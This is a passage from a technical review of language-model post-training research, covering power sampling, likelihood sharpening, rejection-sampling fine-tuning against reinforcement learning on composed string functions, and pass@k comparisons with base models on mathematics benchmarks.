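$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\mu(y^*(x)\,|\,x)}\right]$$

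They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and evaluates their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. Their fine-tuning method comes close to that limit. The coefficient is an average over prompts, and it depends heavily on those where even the likeliest response has a low probability. If the likeliest response has probability 0.1 on half the prompts and 0.0001 on the other half, the coefficient is about 5,000.

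The coverage condition is demanding for long answers. A 600-token solution whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.98 has a total probability of about five in a million. Huang and colleagues therefore also prove versions of their results for responses that are nearly as likely as the most likely one. They also show that, for some simple classes of model, reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid the coverage condition, while fine-tuning on samples would need exponentially many samples.

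This kind of coverage doesn't depend on whether responses are correct. The theorems guarantee that training will find the most likely response, but only experiments can show whether that response is right. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on mathematics, logic and science questions, choosing the most likely of up to 50 responses. This beat ordinary sampling in every case, and it beat greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, for at least one model on every dataset. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-mini on the chosen responses raised its accuracy relative to greedy decoding by 19% on the MATH dataset but only 2% on GSM8K. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run.

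Accuracy sometimes fell as N grew, because the model was too weak for its likelihoods to be a useful guide or because the method picked short responses that skipped the reasoning. The 50 responses nearly always included a correct one, so a checker would have found successes that selecting by likelihood missed. This is less impressive on the true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, where 50 guesses will usually include the right answer.

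### Sampling from the powered distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, left the model untrained and tried to sample from μ^α directly. A common shortcut is to lower the sampling temperature, which raises each next-token probability to the power α and renormalises at every step. (This temperature is separate from β.) Karan and Du prove that the shortcut gives a different distribution. For a first token a, the two methods use these weights:

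$$\text{powered: }\sum_{\text{continuations}}\mu(a,\text{continuation})^\alpha\qquad\text{low temperature: }\Big(\sum_{\text{continuations}}\mu(a,\text{continuation})\Big)^\alpha$$

Suppose a solution can begin by factoring, with probability 0.4, or by substituting, with probability 0.6. Factoring leads to one continuation and substituting leads to two equally likely ones, so the complete solutions have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With α = 4, the powered distribution begins by factoring 61% of the time, because the most likely complete solution begins that way. Low-temperature sampling does so only 16% of the time, because it sharpens the probabilities of the first step without accounting for uncertainty in later steps.

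Exact sampling would require a sum over every possible response, so Karan and Du used a Markov chain. The sampler writes a draft, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version. The acceptance probability depends on the ratio of the two versions' probabilities, each raised to a power, corrected for how likely the sampler was to propose each version. With ten such steps per block of 192 tokens, generating a response uses about nine times as many tokens as usual.

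They compared this with GRPO trained on mathematics problems. HumanEval is a programming test, so it lies outside that training.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling (%) | Low temperature (%) | Power sampling (%) | GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
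| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the Qwen model on MATH-500, power sampling achieved most of GRPO's gain without any reward, but low temperature alone accounted for 19 of power sampling's 25 points. Power sampling's large lead over GRPO with Phi is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because that GRPO run barely improved the model even on mathematics. With many attempts per problem, power sampling solved more of MATH-500 than GRPO, and its coverage converged to the base model's, as one would expect from a method that makes existing solutions more frequent.

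Later work questions whether the gains come from the powered distribution itself. Talwar and colleagues found that, at practical budgets, these samplers mostly keep whatever has the highest likelihood. Copying the likeliest partial responses at intervals was enough to reproduce most of the gains. When they trained models towards μ^α directly, the improvement over low temperature was noisy and limited to some models and tasks. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports that choosing the likeliest of 32 responses was consistently weaker than power sampling, but that baseline involved selecting only among complete responses.

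Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling on three models and found that it added 2 to 4 points on MATH-500, or 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. It brought no consistent gain on the harder AIME problems. Their ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.6, which probably explains part of the contrast with Karan and Du.

### Four objectives in one training framework

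These comparisons set a sampling method against a training method, so they change two things at once. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) used the same policy-gradient training for both kinds of sharpening and changed only the reward and the KL penalty.

| Objective | Reward | KL penalty towards | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Correct final answer | None | Any policy that is always correct |
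| Tilted | Correct final answer | μ^α, with strength β | Proportional to μ^α·exp(r/β) |
| Likelihood sharpening | log μ | None | Always the likeliest response |
| Powered | None | μ^α | Proportional to μ^α |

With α = 1 and β = 10⁻⁴, the exact solution of the tilted objective is nearly the same as the filtered distribution that rejection-sampling fine-tuning targets, so the comparison of targets also applies to weighted imitation.

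Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the MATH dataset, then tested them on MATH-500 and on Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems. The table gives pass@1, using the early-stopped checkpoint for each trained model. Beam search keeps several high-likelihood partial responses during generation.

| Method | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, Minerva | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, Minerva |
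|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 | 23.0 | 38.2 | 10.8 |
| Beam search | 69.2 | 24.6 | 44.8 | 15.4 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 65.8 | 30.7 | 46.3 | 19.3 |
| Likelihood sharpening | 63.5 | 25.2 | 40.9 | 12.2 |
| Powered, α = 2 | 63.1 | 25.6 | 44.6 | 16.1 |
| Task reward | 66.8 | 26.6 | 51.5 | 19.0 |
| Tilted, α = 1, β = 10⁻⁴ | 66.0 | 26.8 | 50.7 | 19.3 |

On these easier sets, the model's own likelihood was often nearly as useful as the checker. With Qwen, beam search beat task reward on MATH-500, and power sampling beat it on Minerva. Among the trained models, however, those trained with the two task-reward objectives scored highest on all four tests.

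For harder problems, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on a larger mathematics dataset and tested it on AIME and on HMMT, another American mathematics competition. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@16, again with early stopping.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.5 / 45.6 | 27.6 / 40.0 | 9.4 / 21.1 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 27.6 / 52.2 | 24.4 / 31.1 | 6.9 / 21.1 |
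| Likelihood sharpening | 35.4 / 60.0 | 28.5 / 53.3 | 13.6 / 30.0 |
| Powered, α = 2 | 34.6 / 62.2 | 28.1 / 45.6 | 15.3 / 32.2 |
| Task reward | 43.4 / 64.4 | 29.0 / 48.9 | 16.6 / 26.7 |
| Tilted, α = 1, β = 10⁻⁴ | 45.3 / 71.1 | 35.8 / 56.7 | 16.0 / 32.2 |

On AIME 2024, likelihood sharpening gained 5.9 points on single attempts, while task reward gained 13.9 and the tilted objective 15.8. The AIME 2025 results are less clear. Likelihood sharpening nearly equalled task reward on pass@1 and beat it on pass@16, by 53.3% to 48.9%. On a 30-problem exam, that gap is little more than one problem, and the final task-reward checkpoint reached 52.2%. The tilted objective scored higher than both methods.

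The power-sampling results probably understate how much the method helps. At α = 1, a power sampler should reproduce the original model, but the one tested scored 22.4% on AIME 2024, while ordinary sampling scored 29.5%. Raising α from 1 to 4 added about 5 points to the power sampler's score.

Response length may also have affected the trained models' scores. Training capped responses at 4,096 tokens, and likelihood sharpening shortened them. If the tests used a similar cap, some of the early gain from likelihood sharpening may have come from solutions that were no longer cut off.

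### Why likelihood training collapses

Results reported with early stopping hide how badly likelihood sharpening eventually fails. By the end of training, it had reduced Qwen3-4B's pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 29.5% to 12.0%, and its pass@16 to 23.3%. The model trained with task reward still scored 40.9% and 66.7%.

This happens because every additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than one, so short responses tend to be more likely. A two-token reply with a probability of 0.1 per token has a total probability of 0.01, about 1,800 times that of the 600-token solution described earlier, even though each token of the solution is far more predictable. Mittal and colleagues saw the training reward rise steadily while responses shortened and accuracy first rose, then fell. The optimiser was raising the reward as intended, so the fall in accuracy came from the choice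 of target.

They checked this explanation by making the two smaller models write to a fixed length during training. The likelihood then covered the whole text, including anything after the end-of-response marker, so stopping early brought no advantage. During testing, responses still ended at the first marker. The table gives pass@1 at the last checkpoint.

| Model and test | Likelihood, variable length | Likelihood, fixed length | Task reward, variable length | Task reward, fixed length |
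|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 19.6 | 60.0 | 66.9 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Minerva | 10.4 | 24.6 | 27.2 | 26.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 1.9 | 44.5 | 51.5 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Minerva | 0.4 | 18.3 | 19.2 | 17.3 |

Fixing the length prevented most of the collapse, which strongly supports the explanation. Likelihood sharpening still trailed task reward by about six points on MATH-500. It also lost variety there, since Qwen's pass@16 ended at 79.6%, below the original model's 87.5%.

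Adding task reward stabilised the variable-length runs too. With α = 4, Qwen2.5-3B finished at 19.8% on MATH-500 without task reward and at 65.6% with the tilted objective at β = 10⁻⁴. One round of weighted imitation should be less prone to collapse than these long runs, because it can only copy responses that the reference policy produced. Repeated rounds could still drift towards short responses.

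Potraghloo and colleagues show that a more careful method can avoid the collapse. The model generates 16 candidate answers, a frozen copy of the original model scores them, and the model trains on them with weights derived from the powered distribution. This is weighted imitation without an outside reward. A correction removes the advantage of stopping early, and a second loss term keeps the next-token probabilities close to the original model's at low temperature. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method beat GRPO by 3.8 points on MATH-500, 4.0 on GSM8K and 5.4 on AIME.

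This result is evidence against any general claim that likelihood sharpening must be unstable or inferior. It is weaker evidence that outside reward is unnecessary. Training used only two prompts per step for 300 steps, and GRPO learned nothing from prompts whose sampled answers all earned the same reward. The leads are also not large compared with the standard error of about 2.9 points. Applying the method after GRPO added up to 9.3 points, so the two signals seem partly complementary.

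### What the outside reward adds

Zhang and colleagues reproduced most of the gain from reward training by using the trained model's choice at about 4% of token positions. These were the positions where Qwen3-4B-Base and a version trained with GRPO had different top-ranked next tokens. Elsewhere, they sampled from the base model. On 120 AIME problems, this raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

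Part of that gain came from the opening word "Alright", which alone raised the base model's score to 13.2%. Keeping this opening but using the base model's top-ranked token at the later points of disagreement gave a score of only 14.7%. Greater confidence in the base model's own choices therefore recovered much less of the gain than using the choices learned from reward.

An outside reward thus provides information about which behaviours to make more likely, and the model's own likelihood is an unreliable substitute for it on hard problems. But the rewarded behaviours may already have been present before training. In the experiments of Mittal and colleagues, the original Qwen3-4B model solved 45.6% of the AIME 2024 problems when given 16 attempts, about as many as the tilted model solved with one. The tilted model solved 71.1% with 16 attempts, but making existing behaviours more likely could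 also produce a gain like this. Raising the success rate on a problem from 2% to 10% per attempt would raise the chance of solving it within 16 attempts from 28% to 81%.

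## Composing string functions: rejection-sampling fine-tuning against online reinforcement learning

A higher score after training is hard to interpret when the original model could already sometimes solve the same problems. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing a task, teaching a model the task's parts, and testing whether further training taught it to combine them. They ran rejection-sampling fine-tuning and policy-gradient reinforcement learning from the same starting model on the same problems.

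### The task and its two training stages

The model has to predict what a short program does to a string. Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 ordinary string functions, such as one that removes vowels and one that doubles every character, and gave them meaningless names like func_2, so a model has to learn what the functions do before it can solve any problem.

In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote ten answers to each of 50,000 single-function problems, with the function's definition in the prompt. The researchers dropped the problems it always solved, kept the remaining correct answers, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 examples. This stage was itself rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and it taught the model to apply a function from its name alone.

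The researchers hid the function definitions throughout the second stage. They trained the model on single functions, on pairs in which one function acts on the output of the other, or on an even mixture of both. They also split the functions into two groups, training on one and testing on combinations from the other, so the model could not succeed by memorising particular pairs.

One of their test problems asks for func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))). The innermost function goes first:

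1. func_2 removes the vowels, which leaves "htk".
2. func_14 doubles every character, which gives "hhttkk".
3. func_10 alternates lower and upper case, which gives "hHtTkK".

The model from the first stage answered "hToEk", which is the original string with only its case alternated. A model trained by reinforcement learning on single functions answered "hTk", leaving out the doubling. A model trained by reinforcement learning on pairs first doubled the letters of the original string, then started again from "htk" and reached the right answer.

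### Accuracy at greater depth

The table gives accuracy on held-out functions by the number of functions in the problem.

| Second-stage training | Two (%) | Three (%) | Four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on pairs, six rounds | 15 | at most 2.6 | near 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27 | about 15 |

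Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90% but taught the model almost nothing about combining them. Reinforcement learning on pairs carried over to problems with three and four functions, which the model had never trained on, whereas rejection-sampling fine-tuning failed even on new pairs.

The skill carried over only partly to deeper compositions. If each function's errors were independent, 64% accuracy on pairs would imply 80% per function, and therefore 51% on three functions and 41% on four. The measured accuracies are about half those figures or less. Some of the shortfall may come from longer intermediate strings, since several of the functions double or repeat their input.

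To see how the models went wrong, Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the models' answers to problems with three functions. For the starting model, the imitation model and the model trained on single functions, more than half of the answers ignored the composition, and more than 35% misread its structure. The model trained by reinforcement learning on pairs never ignored the composition. Its main error, in 55% of answers, was getting an individual function wrong. This is good evidence that this training changed how the model approached the problem as well as how often it succeeded.

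### A thousand attempts per problem

The researchers also gave the starting model up to 1,024 attempts at each of 256 problems per depth. On problems with one or two functions, it almost caught up with the model trained on the mixture. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024.

Sharpening can also widen the gap, so the widening is weaker evidence of a new skill than Yuan and colleagues suggest. If training raised a success rate from 0.01% to 0.1%, the difference would be negligible with one attempt but about 54 points with 1,000. The stronger evidence is that the starting model solved so few of the hardest problems within the budget. A lead of 25 points is about 64 problems out of 256, far too many to attribute to chance. These successes meet the budget-based definition of a new capability, relative to the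 starting model and a budget of about 1,000 attempts. They are not reliable, however, as the trained model usually fails at five functions when it has one attempt.

With the exact update derived earlier, training on problems that compose two functions would not change the policy on problems that compose three. The gain on three-function problems must therefore come from the parameters the network shares across problems.

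The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, given 95, 14 and 18, the player can reach 99 with 95 + 18 − 14. The researchers first taught a model the basics of both tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning only on the string task.

| Training | Countdown with three numbers (%) | With four numbers (%) |
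|---|---|---|
| Basics of both tasks | about 17 | near 0 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on single string functions | about 20 | near 0 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on single functions and pairs | 35 | about 6 |

A model that had the string training but not the Countdown basics failed completely, so the composition skill helped only where the model had the basics. The gain with three numbers looks like sharpening, since the starting model already solved such puzzles 17% of the time. The gain with four numbers might be more than sharpening, but these scores are averages over 32 attempts, and the starting model wasn't tested with more attempts.

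### Why imitation fell behind

Yuan and colleagues ran the imitation baseline for six rounds, each sampling from the latest model, and accuracy barely improved after the first. They do not report the compute that either method used, but a shortage of samples is unlikely to explain this. If each round followed the first stage in drawing ten answers to each of 50,000 problems, the six rounds drew about three million answers. Reinforcement learning used 256 answers per step for about 600 steps, or roughly 150,000, plus an unstated number from problems it discarded because the answers were all right or all wrong.

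The methods differed in several other ways. Reinforcement learning drew fresh answers at every step, whereas imitation refreshed its data only six times. Reinforcement learning also lowered the probability of wrong answers, which imitation discarded. The learning rate for imitation was 20 times as high, which may have encouraged overfitting. All the reported accuracies are for held-out functions, so imitation may have learned to combine the training functions but not new ones. Because reinforcement learning on single functions failed, the experiment isolates the value of composed problems, but it does not show which feature of reinforcement learning mattered.

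*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* has a better-controlled comparison, using a small Transformer trained from scratch on an artificial grammar with rules such as b → dff. The model first learned to apply one rule at a time, in either direction. It then had to reduce a long word to a single symbol within 256 tokens, and was rewarded only for the final symbol and the output format. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time takes too many tokens, so the model needs valid shortcuts. For example, if ae reduces to c and bc reduces to a, the model can go directly from bae to a.

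Both methods in this study sampled from the current policy, with the same prompts, batch size, optimiser and KL penalty. Imitation improved faster at first but then levelled off, and reinforcement learning overtook it, with the largest lead on the hardest problems. Differences in sampling freshness or the amount of data therefore cannot explain this gap. The model trained by imitation also produced plenty of shortcuts, but many broke the grammar's rules.

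The study attributes the difference to failed answers. Suppose that n of G answers to a prompt are correct, and that some habit, such as an invalid shortcut, appears in k⁺ of the correct answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones. GRPO's total push on that habit is proportional to

$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

GRPO therefore discourages a habit that is more common in wrong answers than in correct ones. Suppose all four answers in a group skip a step, and one is still correct because the step happened not to matter. GRPO's update from the correct answer makes skipping more likely, its updates from the three wrong answers make skipping less likely, and these effects cancel out. Imitation trains only on the correct answer, so the model learns to skip the step.

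Something similar may have happened with the string functions, several of which leave many inputs unchanged. Removing vowels does nothing to "htk", and removing repeated neighbours does nothing to most short random strings. A model that ignores such a function can still pass the check, and imitation then trains the model on an answer that ignored the composition. This would fit the failure analysis, in which ignoring the composition remained the imitation model's most common error, but Yuan and colleagues did not measure how many accepted answers were correct despite ignoring it.

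The formula alone cannot explain the gap, because ideal imitation would discourage the same habits. If skipping appears in one of four correct answers and nine of twelve wrong ones, it appears in 62.5% of all answers but only 25% of accepted ones, so a model that matched the accepted answers exactly would skip less often. The two methods push in the same direction for a single tiny step on unlimited fresh samples, so the benefit of using failures must come from limited samples and larger steps. Chance has a large effect in this study because it uses only four answers per prompt.

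The two methods also weighted problems differently. When all four answers to a prompt are correct, imitation trains on all four, while GRPO gets no training signal from them. As the model improves, more of imitation's training goes to problems the model has already mastered. The grammar experiment doesn't separate this effect from the pressure against wrong answers. If the imitation rounds in the string experiment followed the first stage's filter, they probably left out problems that the model always solved, which would have made this effect smaller there.

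### When imitation does teach composition

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that imitation can teach composition when its training examples contain good compositions. Shin, Chen and colleagues trained a six-layer Transformer on the string task with chains of one and two functions, then moved to chains of five. Reinforcement learning never sampled a correct answer, so it never received a reward, even with twice the token budget of the alternative.

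The alternative began with a short round of imitation. A program prompted the model to apply one function at a time, passed each output to the next function, and joined the steps into a complete worked answer. Only 77% of these answers were correct, but after training on them the model succeeded often enough for reinforcement learning to work, and its accuracy then rose steadily.

In another experiment, Shin and colleagues used imitation alone to teach a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Bash pipelines, in which each command passes its output to the next. The model already knew the individual commands. Training on joined-up pipelines of two to four commands also improved its accuracy on pipelines of five and six. Training instead on its own direct attempts at whole pipelines made little difference.

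This result may also explain why the imitation model did so badly on held-out functions. Average accuracy was 88% on pipelines whose commands had all appeared in the multi-command training, 73% when one command had not, and 46% when none had. Yuan and colleagues tested only the last case, in which the model had never practised combining any of the parts.

These experiments show that a model can learn to combine skills by imitation if it has correct combinations to copy, so imitation itself isn't the obstacle. They don't show that reward-weighted imitation would find those combinations by itself. The examples came from a program that knew how to split each problem, whereas rejection-sampling fine-tuning has to select from whole attempts.

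### Training on separate skills

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that training on single functions also fails with data structures such as arrays, heaps and search trees. One group of models trained on single operations and another on sequences of operations, for the same number of training steps. Starting from the array [1, 2, 3], for example, a sequence might insert 4 at position 2, delete position 0, then insert 5 at position 1. Positions count from zero, so the array becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3].

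Training on single operations improved those operations but did little for sequences, especially those that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on sequences improved both. This held for models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. The hardest task was building a segment tree, which requires working through separate branches and then merging their results. Models trained on single operations were close to perfect on individual steps, but their accuracy on whole trees quickly fell to almost zero as the input grew. Models trained on whole trees did much better, though their accuracy also dropped sharply with input size.

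He et al. give two reasons. First, errors compound, so a model that performs each operation correctly 95% of the time completes ten in a row 60% of the time and thirty in a row only 21%. Second, a long sequence produces intermediate states that may never appear in training on single operations. The string experiment suggests a third reason, since models trained on single functions often didn't attempt the rest of the composition.

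The paper also compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on solutions written by a program. Supervised training did well at the training lengths but much worse on longer inputs, while performance fell less with reinforcement learning. This comparison is weaker evidence about weighted imitation than the string experiment, because the supervised model copied templates rather than its own successful answers.

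Two earlier studies of separate training had different results. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, with each skill taught in isolation. Accuracy on each skill often passed 69%, but in almost all cases the models could not solve problems that needed both. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write programs that simulate moving objects, with separate training problems for effects such as gravity and moving boxes. The model then solved 60–70% of problems with some unseen combinations of these effects, up from almost none, but its accuracy stayed near zero on problems that required a qualitatively different kind of motion. Programs may make skills easier to combine, because the code for one effect can often be placed next to the code for another.

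Training on combined problems also seems to help with ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked pairs of existing problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first, then tested models on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 40.3% on these chains after reinforcement learning on the original problems and 69.4% after reinforcement learning on the linked pairs. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 58.5% and 78.4%. Both models already solved many of the chains without training on pairs, so the result supports training on compositions but is weak evidence of a new capability.

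### Longer chains and new structures

A model that can apply two functions in a row may only need to repeat the same procedure once more to apply three. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, criticise earlier work, including the string experiment, for treating composition as chaining. They distinguish solving longer problems from finding an unfamiliar structure at the same length.

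One study used Countdown puzzles, where every solution is an arithmetic expression with a definite structure. For instance, 8 + 2 × 9 ÷ 3 and 5 + 4 × 6 ÷ 2 both have the pattern A × B ÷ C + D. The study trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters by policy gradient on puzzles with three or four numbers. Given 32 attempts per puzzle, the trained models solved 68–75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41–45% of those with six.

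To test for new structures, they removed the pattern A ÷ B + C and all its four-number extensions from the training set. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use these patterns, first with three numbers and then with four. The base model could already write expressions with these patterns, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the sampling budget used in training. Training therefore added the ability to use a familiar pattern in the right place.

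This is better evidence of new combinations than success on longer chains, but the model may still have earned rewards for a removed pattern unless the training set excluded every puzzle that the pattern could solve. A puzzle designed around one pattern can also have a solution that uses another. For example, the numbers 4, 2 and 2 make 4 both as 4 + 2 − 2 and as 4 ÷ 2 + 2.

An expression's structure affected accuracy more than its length did. Among four-number patterns whose main operation is division, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was correct 88% of the time when it divided one pair of numbers by another, 77% when the three-number part came first, and 61% when it came last. In the last case, such as A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), the model has to write the first division before it has worked out the expression that follows. This difficulty didn't appear with supervised training, so the order in which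 a model learns combinations seems to depend on the training method. Findings about which combinations are hard to learn with a policy gradient may therefore not apply to weighted imitation.

### Was composition already in the starting model?

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* objects that the string experiment began with a large pretrained model. Llama's training data contained a lot of code, including nested function calls, so reinforcement learning may have amplified an existing habit of working through them. The starting model also had 5% accuracy with three functions, so it already had some ability, although some of those successes may have been luck.

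The first training stage strengthens the objection because it trained the model on about 116,000 examples in which the right response was to apply one function and stop. This could have suppressed an existing ability to handle nested calls, and reinforcement learning on pairs could then have restored it. The starting model's tendency to ignore all but one function fits this explanation. A simple test would be to give the original Llama the function definitions and problems with three or more functions. If it did well, much of the apparent new skill would be an existing ability applied to functions with new names.

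Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) provide some support for the objection in *Select and Improve*. They taught a small Qwen model to solve disguised arithmetic problems by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or by either method at random. They then used reinforcement learning on longer problems. Models that knew only one method levelled off at about 60% or 50%, while those that knew both learned which to use and reached at least 95%. No new method emerged, and the researchers regard chaining more steps as an improvement to an existing strategy rather than a separate mechanism.

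In reply, Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by combining existing abilities. On this view, a skill can be new even if its parts were familiar, since people also build new skills from old ones. Qu likewise argues that pure reweighting cannot explain the string result.

The grammar experiment gives this reply its best support, because the researchers controlled everything the model had seen. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups within 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved some of them within 16. This failure depends partly on the token limit, since the pretrained model might have solved some of the problems one step at a time with longer answers. The result also held for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model simplifying logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6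 and 4 of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty within 16 attempts, while its starting policy rarely solved any of them within 1,024. In seven of nine cases, the trained model correctly applied one kind of shortcut that training had never required, but it failed in all eleven cases that called for a structurally different one.

In the same study, shortcuts emerged only when pretraining had included long runs of consecutive reductions. A model that saw about as many reductions, but more scattered, never learned to use shortcuts reliably. The model therefore needed some experience of chaining steps, even though the pretraining data contained no finished shortcuts.

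Under the budget-based definition, the reply is right about reinforcement learning, because an ability can be new to a model even if it developed from familiar parts. The objection still helps predict which abilities training can add. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning produced no comparable gain in the string experiment, and imitation levelled off early in the grammar experiment even with fresh samples at every step.

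## Mathematics problems: what the base model could already solve

The string-function experiment worked because its designers controlled much of what the model had learned beforehand. Researchers can't do that with ordinary mathematics problems, because pretraining data includes a great deal of mathematics. Instead, they give the base model many attempts at each problem and check whether the trained model solves any that the base model never does. Usually the trained model solves far more problems on a single attempt, but the base model catches up with or overtakes it after tens or hundreds of attempts.

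### Why the curves cross

Suppose a test has one hard problem and one easy one. The base model solves the hard problem with probability 0.02 and the easy one with probability 0.30. After training, the probabilities are 0.0005 and 0.90.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.56 |
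| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

The trained model's early lead comes entirely from the easy problem, where it has nothing more to gain after a few attempts. The base model keeps gaining on the hard problem, so it is ahead from the seventh attempt. With 10,000 attempts the trained model almost catches up, because training has made success on the hard problem 40 times rarer but not impossible.

Limited sampling can cause this, although exact reweighting with 0/1 rewards could not. If a training step draws eight answers per problem, then 85% of the time all eight answers to the hard problem are wrong. In those steps the update comes only from the easy problem, and it can change the model's answers to the hard one because the two problems share parameters.

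### Base models with up to 1,024 attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found crossing curves in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama against versions of the same models that other groups had trained by policy gradient on checked answers. Each model got 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger test sets and 1,024 on small competition sets such as AIME.

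On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Two models known for strong AIME scores started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on the 2024 exam but lost the lead as the number of attempts grew. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of that exam's 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. If each change were due to chance, all four would go in the same direction one time in eight, so this exam is weak evidence by itself. The same pattern across many models and larger test sets is much stronger evidence.

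The released models differed in their data and training methods, so Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems, using six policy-gradient algorithms. The table shows some of the results on 821 held-out problems from the same collection and on MATH-500.

| Model | Held-out, pass@1 (%) | Held-out, pass@256 (%) | MATH-500, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
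| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 96.8 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 96.4 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's headline claim. Several algorithms nearly tripled single-attempt accuracy without reducing coverage, and on MATH-500 all six ended with slightly higher coverage than the base model, but none of them added much. Coverage clearly fell only with longer training, when GRPO's coverage of the held-out problems dropped by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the held-out ones, so part of the loss may be overfitting to a small training set.

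Low randomness in the trained model's answers explains only part of the gap. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

### Checking the reasoning behind rare successes

A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, which matters more as the number of attempts grows. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems and solved 24 of them at least once by valid reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, the base model had valid solutions for five of its six clear cases, and the trained model for four of its six. When they removed 12 AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without writing any reasoning,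 the curves barely changed. The curves also crossed in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes every test. Most of the base model's rare successes therefore seem to come from valid reasoning, though the AIME check covers only a handful of problems.

Their perplexity test is less convincing. They took two AIME problems, sampled 16 solutions to each from the trained model, and measured how predictable those solutions were under the base model. They were about as predictable as the base model's own most typical solutions, which is consistent with sharpening. But perplexity averages over a whole text, so it can hide a few decisive words that the base model would rarely produce. Suppose the base model gives 20 words in a 1,000-word solution a probability of 1% each and every other word 95%. The solution's perplexity is 1.15, against 1.05 for one without the unlikely words, even though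 the base model would produce all 20 of them only about once in 10⁴⁰ attempts.

Yue and colleagues contrast reinforcement learning with distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved clearly more problems at every budget after training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Distillation is also imitation, so imitation can extend what a model solves. The sharpening argument applies to reward-weighted imitation because the model being trained generates the examples.

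### Longer training on more varied tasks

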